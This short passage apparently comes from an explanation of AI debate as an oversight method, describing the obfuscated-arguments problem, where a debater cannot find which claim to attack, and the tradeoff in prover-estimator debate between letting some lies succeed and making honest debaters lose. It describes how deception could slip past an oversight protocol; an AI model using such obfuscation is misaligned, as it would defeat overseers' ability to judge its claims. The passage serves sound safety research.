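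Holding a debater to fixed claims isn't enough to expose an obfuscated argument, because Bob doesn't know which claim to attack. The designer therefore has to decide who wins when neither side can locate a flaw. If the argument is accepted, some lies will succeed, but if it is rejected, as in prover-estimator debate, an honest debater will lose with some arguments that are true but long and delicate.
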